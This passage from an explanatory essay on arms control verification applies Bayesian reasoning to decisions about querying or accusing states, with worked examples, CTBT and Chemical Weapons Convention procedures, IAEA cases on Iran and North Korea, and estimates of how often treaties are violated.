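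American governments have differed on how much a missed violation matters. O'Neill recalls that the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification to permit a timely response to militarily significant cheating. By that standard, a few missiles outside their permitted area matter little, so the threshold for an accusation over them is high. President Reagan told Congress in 1985 that strict compliance with all provisions was fundamental. By that standard, even a minor breach is serious, so the threshold is lower.

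M, the harm from missing a violation, is also smaller than the damage from the violation itself, because it counts only the damage that an accusation would avert. An accused state may continue the violation or do something worse. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, censured Iran for failing to cooperate with an inquiry. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), Iran responded by announcing that it would start several thousand advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If an accusation would avert only 10 of the 40 units of damage, the two-option threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If it would make matters worse, V1 is lower than V3 and the inspector should not accuse at any probability, unless the accusation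 has another benefit, such as deterring other states.

A false accusation can damage the accuser's credibility. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that China's ambassador called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing and said such smears damaged America's standing. Violators and complying states would both be expected to deny such a charge, so the denial is weak evidence about the test. But the damage to America's standing would be real if the charge were wrong.

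The accuser may also abandon the treaty or moratorium because of a mistake. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who made the charge, suggested that the alleged Chinese tests had motivated President Trump's call to resume American tests. If such a suspicion is false, both countries can end up testing because of an earthquake or a chemical blast.

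A mistaken accusation can also weaken verification itself. In 2023, in response to what it described as Russian violations, the United States stopped giving Russia the data updates, most notifications and missile test data due under New START, and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. The U.S. Department of State described these steps as proportionate and reversible. If a government took similar steps against a partner that had complied, the partner would have a reason to do the same, and both would know less about each other.

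People who weigh such harms by intuition often set a threshold far from the one their own estimates imply. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies in which health workers stated how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would start treatment. Most said 20 to 50 per cent, but calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold at 2 to 3 per cent. One explanation the reviewers discuss is that clinicians mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it. In a small Rwandan study, adding regret and cost to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 per cent, still well below the 52.5 per cent that participants had named.

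Officials may have a similar aversion to accusing an innocent state, which the formula can represent with a higher value of F. But the aversion can also come from misjudging how much harm each error does. An official who requires near-certainty before an accusation should be ready to say that a false accusation is many times worse than a missed violation.

### When a query warns the violator

A violator who receives a query learns that the inspector has noticed something and can then move equipment, clean a building or prepare a cover story, so the query is less likely to find evidence. In the example, if a query's detection probability falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the range in which it is worthwhile narrows to probabilities of a violation between 7 and 29 per cent. An inspector who is 40 per cent sure of a violation should then accuse at once, although a query would have been best before.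 If the detection probability falls below about 18 per cent, a query is never worthwhile.

A clean answer is also weaker evidence of compliance when a violator has had time to prepare. If the probability of a violation is 16 per cent, a clean answer to the original query would lower it to 2 per cent. If preparation cut the query's detection probability to 50 per cent, a clean answer would lower the probability of a violation only to 9 per cent, and a second query of the same kind would probably fail in the same way.

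Delay can do harm even if nobody hides anything, because the violation may continue while the inspector waits for an answer. Suppose a query still finds 90 per cent of violations but the delay adds 10 units of damage to each violation. The upper threshold falls from 63 to 36 per cent, while the lower one rises only from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent. Concealment and delay are therefore mainly reasons to accuse rather than query when the evidence is already fairly strong.

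How much a violator can hide depends on the type of evidence. Soldiers can drive a mobile missile away within hours, but no government can remove the cavity that an underground nuclear explosion leaves in the rock. The radioactive xenon that may seep from the cavity decays on its own, and xenon-133, the most useful isotope, has a half-life of about five days.

A state's refusal to answer is also evidence. Suppose that violators refuse 60 per cent of the time and complying states 10 per cent of the time. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises a 16 per cent probability of violation to 54 per cent. That is below the 63 per cent at which an accusation becomes better than a query. But if the refusal means that the inspector cannot get any further answer, the choice is again between accusing and staying silent, the threshold drops to 20 per cent, and the inspector should accuse.

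Complying states have reasons to refuse too, mainly to protect military secrets. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of its 1985 book on verification, describes how the Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test flight, in the mid-1970s. The United States used telemetry to check the payload a missile could lift, which the SALT II treaty limited, but the same data helped it estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. A common understanding attached to the treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. In 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet violations. The Soviet Union would have had a motive to encrypt even if it kept every limit, so encryption was weaker evidence of a forbidden missile than a refusal with no innocent motive would have been.

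### Clarification and inspection under two treaties

Most queries in the example go to states that have complied. If queries are expensive or humiliating to receive, complying states will resent the system, and a hostile government could send groundless queries to harass a rival or collect its secrets. Treaty negotiators therefore have to let states send queries easily enough to catch violators while making the system hard to abuse.

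The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, and Article IV sets out steps for resolving concerns (CTBTO, 2023). States should first try, whenever possible, to resolve a concern among themselves. A state that receives a request for clarification must answer within 48 hours. The requesting state may instead ask the treaty's Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, to obtain the answer. If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for further clarification, and then for a meeting of the Council.

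Any party can also request an on-site inspection without first going through clarification. The request must rest on data from the monitoring network, on technical information from a state's national technical means, or on both. The state to be inspected learns of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to explain the event. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it. The team must reach the country within six days of the request.

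The team sends a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. Drilling for samples and any extension beyond 60 days each need a new majority vote in favour. The inspectors report facts, including how much access they had. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection.

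Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, has the same basic sequence but a different default for inspections. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

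| | CTBT | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 48 hours | 10 days |
| Vote on an inspection | At least 30 of 51 must vote for it, within 96 hours | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote against it, within 12 hours |
| Warning before inspectors arrive | Up to nearly six days | At least 12 hours |
| Sanctions for abuse | Pay for preparations; lose the right to request inspections or to sit on the Council for a time | Council examines whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs |

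The vote under the CTBT protects complying states from harassment but may also protect a violator with allies. If a violator could gather enough votes and abstentions to block half of all requests, a query with a 90 per cent detection probability would catch only 45 per cent of violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds if at least 11 members decline to vote against it, which also makes a weakly founded request harder to stop. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A plausible reason is that everyone would see the request as an accusation, so governments treat it as a much more serious step than a query.

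Neither treaty punishes a state merely for a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. A rule that did so would discourage honest queries. If the inspector in the example lost 3 units every time it queried a complying state, the lower threshold would rise from 4.1 to 11 per cent, and many weak alarms worth a query would go unexamined. Both treaties aim their sanctions at abuse, so the Council must judge whether a government had reasonable grounds when it asked.

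The CTBT's clarification and inspection rules cannot take effect until nine more of the 44 states listed in an annex ratify the treaty. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When American officials made their charge against China in 2026, there was no Council to call for an explanation or send a team. In a statement that February, the CTBTO (2026) pointed out that the CTBT provides mechanisms for explosions too small for its network to detect reliably, but that states can use them only once the treaty is in force. Governments can still question each other directly, but there is no deadline for an answer.

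### Questions and special inspections by the IAEA

The IAEA has safeguards agreements in force with most countries, and its inspectors routinely ask about discrepancies and stray particles. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that 142 states had in force at the end of 2024, they can also visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material. The IAEA calls this "complementary access".

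A special inspection is a rarer step. The IAEA can request one when it concludes that a state's information and explanations, together with routine inspections, are not enough for it to do its job. It must consult the state and needs the state's agreement to visit additional places, although the Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea after its samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused and a month later gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to accept safeguards. It suspended the withdrawal in June.

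The refusal was strong evidence, since a government with accurate accounts had little reason to accept such consequences to keep inspectors away from two sites. It also shows that a formal query can do nearly as much damage as an accusation, because the IAEA lost access when it most wanted it.

### How the State Department words its findings

The U.S. Department of State reports to Congress every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The department uses "violation" when the government has determined that a state acted contrary to its obligations. It uses "compliance concerns" when the government has reason to believe that a state may not have complied but has made no determination because factual or legal uncertainty remains. For political commitments that are not legally binding, the corresponding terms are "non-adherence" and "adherence concerns". The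 department says it tries to settle concerns through diplomacy whenever possible.

These categories resemble the three responses. In the 2025 edition the department concluded that the evidence did not support a finding that Burma had violated the NPT in 2024, but it remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work. It judged Syria to be in violation for failing to declare a reactor at al-Kibar, which was destroyed in 2007, but expressed only concern about whether Syria still had undeclared nuclear material. An inspector can therefore accuse a state of breaching one obligation while still asking about another.

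The department attaches no probabilities to its terms, so a reader cannot tell whether a "violation" means the department is 70 or 99 per cent sure, or whether a "concern" begins at 5 or 40 per cent. A concern may also have nothing to do with probability, since the government can know exactly what a state did and still be unsure whether the treaty forbids it. Publishing a concern lets the state's rivals read it, so it is no longer a quiet query. The department avoids this for some findings by putting them in classified annexes.

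Officials do not always express the same level of confidence about an event. DiNanno said outright that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Seventeen days after that statement, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, described the event to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as a "probable explosion", which left it unclear how sure the United States was.

Wording matters less if outsiders can check the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, criticised an edition of the report from the first Trump administration for offering little evidence, and noted that it appeared while the administration was withdrawing from arms control agreements. Some evidence will inevitably be secret, but if other states cannot check a government's accusations, the government has to rely on its reputation,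 so each false accusation makes the next one less persuasive.

### The uranium particles in Iran

In 2003 IAEA inspectors took swipe samples at Natanz, where Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had never declared making. Iran might have secretly enriched uranium to a level useful for weapons. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, although it had earlier told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges at home.

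The enriched uranium particles found in Iran were about as likely if it had imported contaminated equipment as if it had a secret weapons effort, so they could not distinguish between the two explanations. They were strong evidence against Iran's description of its programme, in which the centrifuges were home-made and had never touched enriched uranium. A query was the right response on almost any estimate of the harm from a false accusation or a missed violation, because an answer could show which explanation was correct.

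The inquiry also gave Iran warning. The IAEA wanted to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, but Iran did not allow it until August 2003. By then somebody had altered the building considerably. The samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas without telling the IAEA, which breached its safeguards agreement.

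Tracing the particles at Natanz took two more years. Pakistan, where the parts had originated, supplied centrifuge components for comparison. In September 2005 the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles came from abroad, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about all the contamination. The alarm had correctly pointed to hidden nuclear work, but the most worrying explanation, that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself, was probably wrong.

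A second set of particles has proved harder to explain. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA used complementary access to visit three places that Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. It could do so because Iran applied the Additional Protocol until early 2021. The samples contained processed uranium, and the IAEA suspected that the material or activities dated from around 2003.

The questions had mixed results over the next four years. Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium (uranium left over from enrichment) at Marivan. In May 2023 the IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it did not withdraw its view that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work there. Iran had given no technically credible explanation for Turquzabad or Varamin by the end of 2024. It maintained that it had declared everything, and that nobody had ever carried out nuclear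 work or stored nuclear material at Turquzabad.

In 2022 the IAEA checked 302.7 kg of natural uranium from old experiments at a Tehran laboratory and found that the quantity did not match Iran's declaration. Iran sent revised accounts in February 2024. The IAEA replied in May that a discrepancy of about 30 kg remained and that the measurement errors Iran cited could not explain it. The discrepancy was still unresolved in November.

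The State Department assessed that Iran had not made a weapon in 2024. It still found a violation, because Iran had not given adequate answers about the sites and the missing uranium and had refused to hand over early design information for new plants. Nobody outside Iran could be sure what had happened at Varamin two decades earlier, but after the query everybody on the Board could see whether Iran had answered. On 12 June 2025 the Board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

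That accusation was well founded, but the IAEA still had no answer to its original question to Iran, which was where the uranium, or the equipment that had carried it, was now. A state can fail to answer because it is hiding material, because the answer would embarrass it or because it wants something in exchange.

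## How often do states violate arms control treaties?

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation duties, the first such finding against that country in almost 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025). The Board has made very few such findings against any state. An inspector could start from their number to estimate a base rate and use it in place of the 1 per cent prior in the worked examples. But the historical record yields rates from under 0.1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, depending on what counts as a violation and what the number of violations is divided by.

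### Eight cases before the IAEA Board

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, counted eight states whose breaches the Director General had reported to the Board in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The Board found four of them non-compliant and reported them to the UN Security Council for action: Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. It judged that Romania and Libya had corrected their breaches, and reported them to the Council only for information. It expressed serious concern about South Korea and Egypt but did not report them to the Council.

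The 2025 finding against Iran can reasonably be counted as a second violation, because the Board closed its older Iranian file in December 2015 and the new finding concerned conduct since 2019. Several Board resolutions on undeclared sites in Iran between 2020 and 2025 made no formal finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), the resolution refers to "continued non-compliance", so the vote was a further step in the 2025 case. The total is therefore five findings against four states. Including the Board's later resolutions on North Korea, in 1994 and 2003, would raise it to seven.

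These few cases remain after several rounds of screening. IAEA inspectors begin with discrepancies, such as a difference between a plant's records and what they see there. A discrepancy that involves a significant quantity of nuclear material becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the Director General. The state gets a chance to explain either one. Officials then decide how to word a report, sometimes avoiding the term "non-compliance", and the Board's 35 member governments decide what to call the case.

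Politics affects that last step. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges*, an American commentary, describes diplomats' difficulty in assembling votes against Iran even after the Director General had documented multiple breaches. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* argues that the South Korean and Egyptian cases were in effect non-compliance too. Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme but is not one of the four because the Board treated the matter as corrected.

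### The same record per state, per year and per obligation

Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, avoids the Board's politics by counting weapons programmes. He treats an NPT member as a violator in any year in which it was seeking nuclear weapons. He leaves out the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, and minor breaches such as late notice of a new plant. By this definition, nine members were violators at some point between 1968 and 2010. They include South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, neither of which the Board found non-compliant.

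Kaplow's data cover 5,662 state-years, where a state-year is one member in one calendar year. The next table extends the count to the end of 2025 by assuming about 185 members without recognised nuclear weapons, which brings the total to roughly 8,400.

| What the analyst counts | Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the Board found non-compliant | 4 | 185 states | 2.2% |
| States whose breaches reached the Board | 8 | 185 states | 4.3% |
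| Members that sought weapons, 1968–2010 | 9 | 185 states | 4.9% |
| Separate Board findings | 5 | 8,400 state-years | 0.06% |
| Weapons programmes, 1968–2010 | 9 | 5,662 state-years | 0.16% |
| Members without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1995 | – | All members | 45% |

The rates per state cover half a century, so an inspector who wants a prior for this year needs a rate per state-year. The rate at which programmes start also differs from the share of years in which one is under way, because a programme can last many years. Libya's ran from 1970 to 2003 and Syria's from 2001 to 2007. If the nine programmes lasted 15 years on average, they filled 135 state-years, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The share cannot exceed 4.6 per cent, because no more than six members were seeking weapons at any one time. If the prior is the yearly start rate, a standard alarm raises it from 0.16 per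 cent to 3 per cent. If the prior is the share of years with a programme under way, the same alarm raises it from 2.4 per cent to 32 per cent. An inspector whose instruments detect a working enrichment plant should use the second prior, because the plant may have been running for years.

The last row of the table covers a different obligation. The NPT requires members to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of joining. Kaplow reports that only 55 per cent had one in 1995, although some of the rest had joined too recently to be late. Most of the members that missed the deadline had little or no nuclear industry. North Korea, however, joined in 1985, did not conclude its agreement until 1992, and was separating plutonium in the meantime.

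The NPT also obliges the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Before the treaty's 2005 review conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that many non-nuclear states believed those powers had not kept this commitment. An analyst who agreed would put the violation rate for that obligation at 100 per cent.

### Is every treaty broken sooner or later?

Counting by treaty gives a much bleaker picture. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, examine four cases in which nobody disputes that a violation took place:

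- Germany evaded the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty between the world wars.
- The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited.
- Iraq defied the disarmament resolutions that the Security Council passed after the 1991 Gulf War.
- North Korea broke the NPT and a series of later nuclear agreements.

Four cases chosen because they were violations cannot be used to estimate how common violations are. The three researchers concede that their sample may be skewed but maintain that agreements of the past century that nobody ever violated are "rare indeed".

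Almost every large treaty could be broken at some point even if violations are rare for any one state. Suppose that each party has a 1-in-1,000 chance of violating a treaty in a given year. With 150 parties over 40 years, or 6,000 state-years, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99 per cent. With two parties over 20 years, it is about 4 per cent. Even if almost every large treaty is broken, that is therefore a poor reason to suspect a particular party.

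At least two states have seriously violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. President Yeltsin renounced the biological weapons programme that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Iraq built a biological arsenal. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Spring, 1999) cites both as evidence that states will cheat on a treaty nobody can verify. Spring wrote it for the Heritage Foundation to persuade the Senate to reject the test ban, but the US arms control agency had also named the two countries, under an administration that supported both the convention and the test ban. Two violators among well over a hundred parties is a low rate, but the convention has no inspectors, so there is little evidence about whether the others comply.

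### Violations that nobody detected

Suppose that every recorded violation is genuine but that the verification system misses some. Then:

True rate = detected rate / detection probability

Nine detected weapons programmes among 185 states give a rate of 4.9 per cent. The true rate was 5.4 per cent if the detection probability was 90 per cent, 9.7 per cent if it was 50 per cent, and 24 per cent if it was 20 per cent. However, the analyst cannot find the detection probability without knowing how many violations went undetected, which is what the formula is meant to estimate.

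Past programmes came to light in ways that suggest routine inspections missed a good deal. The scale of Iraq's effort emerged after the country lost a war. A new Romanian government reported in 1992 that its predecessor had secretly reprocessed nuclear fuel in a laboratory in 1985. Israel's bombing of a reactor in 2007 exposed the Syrian programme, and an Iranian exile group revealed Iran's hidden sites in 2002. North Korea is the main case in which IAEA inspections found the evidence. Heinonen explains that finding secret plants usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks. This list cannot include any programme that a government ended quietly and never admitted.

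Kaplow points out that a record may show few violations because they are rare or because they are hard to detect. Strong verification makes the first explanation more plausible. But verification has varied so much in strength that no single detection probability fits the whole record. The share of NPT members with a comprehensive safeguards agreement rose from 55 per cent in 1995 to 87 per cent in 2010. Many of these states had signed a "small quantities protocol", which exempted states with little nuclear material from most inspections. Until the IAEA revised the protocol in 2005, the agency could not check whether a state qualified.

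Recorded violations can also rise because verification has improved and inspectors are finding more of them. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* treats the exposure of North Korea's violations as a success for the NPT, since the treaty could never enforce compliance by itself. Conversely, the lack of new discoveries in Iran is not a sign of compliance, because the IAEA has done almost no safeguards work there since the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026.

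### Correcting a count for false alarms

False alarms, by contrast, raise the count. Koch and colleagues describe their Iraqi case as one of "real and apparent" violations because Iraq's obstruction had convinced many governments that it was hiding weapons stockpiles, which searches after the 2003 invasion failed to find. A list of accusations would include those stockpiles.

If analysts know a system's error rates, they can work backwards from the share of cases that trigger an alarm. Call this share a. It is the denominator in Bayes' rule:

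a = pd + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (a − f) / (d − f)

If the standard system raises an alarm in 6 per cent of cases, the estimated violation rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 1.1 per cent. Using the alarm share as the violation rate would overstate the estimate more than fivefold.

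The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm probability, which the analyst rarely knows exactly. In the next table, the alarm share stays at 6 per cent and the detection probability at 0.95.

| True false-alarm probability | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 6% | 0% |
| 7% | −1.1% |

An error of one percentage point can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, and a slightly larger one can make it negative, which is impossible. If 1 case in 1,000 were a violation, the standard system would raise an alarm in 5.09 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent if there were no violations. To detect the difference, an analyst would need to know the false-alarm probability to within less than a tenth of a percentage point. When violations are rarer than the error in that probability, the estimate mostly reflects the error.

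When there are few cases, the corrected estimate is imprecise even if the error rates are known exactly. Among 185 states in one year, an alarm share of 6 per cent is 11 alarms, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around the corrected estimate of 1.1 per cent runs from about −3 to 5 per cent. The correction is therefore useful for seismic events or monthly plant accounts, where there may be thousands of cases, but of little use for a single year of state behaviour.

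### An average that describes no state

Suppose that 180 states each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of violating a treaty in a given year, and five others each have a 1-in-25 chance.

| Group | Yearly violation rate | Probability of a violation after a standard alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 180 ordinary states | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 5 high-risk states | 4% | 44% |
| All 185, on average | 0.12% | 2.2% |

An inspector who used the average would overestimate the risk twelvefold for the ordinary states and underestimate it more than thirtyfold for the other five. The numbers are invented, but NPT cases are also concentrated in a few states. Nine members had weapons programmes, and Iran and North Korea account for most of the Board's findings and repeat resolutions.

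The remedy is a narrower reference class, the set of cases from which the analyst calculates the rate. Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments and governments that had an agreement forced on them are more prone to violations. In Kaplow's regressions, a war in the previous five years and a less democratic government were each associated with higher odds of a weapons programme. So was a defence pact with a nuclear power, although such a pact ought to reduce a state's need for its own bomb. This result shows the limits of working with nine violators.

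The rate also changes with time. Kaplow's main hypothesis is that states keep such a promise only while they expect enough others to keep it. In his simplest model, each additional violator over the previous three years roughly doubled a member's odds of having a programme. A state's own new programme adds to that trend, which would exaggerate the link unless the calculation excludes it. Violations also clustered by decade, with several programmes in the 1970s and no new ones in the 1990s. If violations encourage further violations, a base rate from a decade with few violations will be too low for a decade in which they are increasing.

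Narrower classes contain fewer cases, however. For an alarm about Iran, an analyst could start from the rate across all members, which is roughly 0.1 per cent a year whether it is based on Board findings or weapons programmes. A standard alarm raises that prior to 2 per cent. The analyst could instead use the four states that the Board had already found non-compliant, two of which, North Korea and Iran, it later found in breach again. If that 50 per cent rate covers 20 years, the prior is about 3.4 per cent a year, which a standard alarm raises to 40 per cent. With the losses in the earlier example, an inspector who used the first class would do nothing and one who used the second would send a query. But with only four cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 50 per cent runs from 7 to 93 per cent, and North Korea's later breaches were partly a continuation of the first.

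No formula determines the right reference class. The analyst can at least define it by features known before the alarm, since someone who picks the class afterwards can get almost any answer. If two defensible classes lead to different responses, as they do here, the disagreement is about the prior probability of a violation, and a more detailed account of the alarm will not settle it. Governments that share all the historical data may therefore still disagree about what the same state intends.

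### Mistakes are commoner than cheating

Most ways to break a safeguards agreement don't involve a plan to build a bomb. A state can misreport its stocks, declare a plant too late or fail to keep the required records. Kaplow mentions an argument by the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes that a lack of administrative capacity explains some, perhaps most, violations of agreements that require a state to do something. The late safeguards agreements fit this description, since many small countries without reactors probably had little reason to hurry.

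Suppose that in 10,000 state-years there are 500 honest breaches and 10 cases of deliberate cheating, and that the standard system is equally likely to detect either. It raises about 475 alarms for the honest breaches, 9 or 10 for the cheating and 475 for states that have complied. Roughly half of the 959 alarms are for actual breaches, but only about 1 in 100 is for deliberate cheating.

A base rate that includes honest breaches is therefore suitable for estimating whether a state has broken the treaty, but it badly overstates the chance that the state is building a weapon. The inspector should keep the two rates separate and expect the probability of detection to differ too. Clerks do not hide their mistakes, so honest breaches are probably easier to detect than a secret programme. If so, the recorded share of cheating is too low, although only a very large correction would make cheating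 more common than honest breaches.

### When the record contains no violations

Heinonen notes that none of his eight states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time of its breach. This gives a breach rate of zero for states with the protocol, but it does not show that such states cannot cheat.

When no violations have been observed, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no violations in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is approximately 3/n. Suppose, for round numbers, that 100 states had the protocol in force for 15 years each, or 1,500 state-years. The upper limit is then 3/1,500, so the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.2 per cent a year. The earlier figure of about 3,000 complying cases without an alarm came from the same rule.

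Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After k violations in n cases, it puts the probability of a violation in the next case at:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For a treaty with no violations in 1,500 state-years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/1,502 chance, or about 0.07 per cent, that a given state will violate it in the next year. The same method gives a chance of about 6 per cent that at least one of the 100 states will do so in that year.

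Both rules have serious weaknesses when applied to treaties. They count only detected violations, so if inspectors catch half, the upper limit doubles to 0.4 per cent. They also assume that every state-year is an independent draw from the same distribution, but 15 years without a detected violation in Switzerland are weak evidence of how a future military government elsewhere will behave. States that accepted the protocol early may also have been the ones with nothing to hide.

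Laplace's rule also has the weakness of assuming at the start that every possible rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. This hardly matters after 1,500 state-years, although the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, would halve the estimate. The starting assumption matters much more for a new treaty. If two parties have kept an agreement for five years, they provide ten state-years, and Laplace's rule gives each a 1-in-12 chance of a violation next year. Most of that 8 per cent comes from the starting assumption. The rule of three is no better here, since its upper limit is about 30 per cent.

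A count of zero violations may also be revised later. Between July 2021 and June 2022 the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant designs and 140 visits under complementary access, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The agency's Board made no finding of non-compliance in those twelve months. Treating the 3,078 visits as independent trials would put the violation rate below 0.1 per cent per visit. Three years later the Board found that Iran had been failing to cooperate fully since 2019, so at least one violation had been in progress throughout those twelve months.

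### May the IAEA treat states differently?

If the risk differs so much between states, inspecting them all in the same way seems wasteful. The IAEA used to set its inspection effort mainly by the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material, so much of that effort went to countries with large civil industries, such as Japan and Canada. Over the past two decades it has moved towards a "state-level" approach, in which analysts consider a country as a whole. They identify the technical routes it could take to obtain material for a weapon, estimate how long each would take, and plan inspections accordingly.

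The analysts also consider "State-specific factors", which include the type of safeguards agreement, the country's nuclear facilities and skills, the quality of its national accounting system, how far it cooperates, and the IAEA's past experience there.

Russia led the objections when the approach came under scrutiny in 2012, and several other governments shared its concerns. They argued that states with the same kind of agreement have the same obligations, so inspecting them unequally would be discriminatory. They thought a factor such as cooperation left room for political judgement, and they feared that the IAEA would rely on intelligence from a state's rivals. IAEA officials replied that the factors were objective, that they followed the same procedure for every state, and that their analysis of technical routes involved no judgement about a government's intentions. Further explanations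 in 2014 eased the dispute but did not end it.

The worry about intelligence is hard to remove because, as Heinonen's point about secret plants shows, the IAEA cannot do without information from governments. The argument about equality is partly about priors. Equal scrutiny makes sense if all states pose the same risk, and the record shows that they don't. A country's nuclear facilities affect what it could do, and a technical assessment of them is fairly easy to defend. A state's past cooperation is much closer to a base rate for that state, but it is very uncertain because the sample is so small.

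Unequal inspection can also distort the record used to decide where to inspect. Suppose two states each have a 2 per cent chance of a violation in a year, but inspectors detect 80 per cent of violations in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The first will appear four times as likely to break its obligations. If the IAEA then moves more inspectors to the first state, the gap in the record will widen even though the two are equally risky. To correct for this, analysts need to know how hard the IAEA looked in each state as well as what it found. Choosing some inspections at random, with the same chance of selection everywhere, would give them a fairer comparison.

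## Why do governments with the same evidence disagree about a violation?

Two governments can receive the same alarm, reason correctly about it and reach opposite conclusions. O'Neill traces this to their priors. A government that has always believed its treaty partner wants to keep the agreement will need strong evidence to conclude otherwise, while one that distrusts the partner will need very little. Because a prior can rest on real experience of the other state's aims and political culture, he does not regard this difference as prejudice or stubbornness. The historical record also does not supply a single base rate that both governments must accept.

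### The same alarm with two priors

Suppose a trusting government puts the probability of a violation at 1 per cent and a suspicious one puts it at 30 per cent. Both receive the standard alarm and accept that its likelihood ratio is 19.

| | Trusting government | Suspicious government | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| After one alarm | 16% | 89% | 73 |
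| After a second, independent alarm | 78% | 99% | 21 |
| After a third | 98.6% | 99.97% | about 1 |

The first alarm more than doubles the gap between the two governments, although neither has made a mistake. With the losses assumed earlier, the trusting government should send a query and the suspicious one should accuse. Each may then suspect the other of bad faith. After the second alarm, both should accuse.

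The suspicious government's odds of a violation stay about 42 times the trusting government's, because each alarm multiplies both by 19. The percentages converge only because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Weak evidence therefore takes a long time to produce agreement. It would take ten independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to raise the trusting government's estimate from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent.

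### When finding nothing changes nothing

The two governments' estimates will converge only if they also agree on what the evidence would look like if the state were cheating. Suppose inspectors search ten sites and find nothing, and that searches never produce false alarms. The trusting government thinks each search had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation if there was one. Ten empty searches then have a likelihood ratio of 1/1,024, which would lower even a 30 per cent prior to 0.04 per cent. The suspicious government believes a violator would hide everything, so an empty search is certain whether or not there is a violation. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 30 per cent however many searches find nothing.

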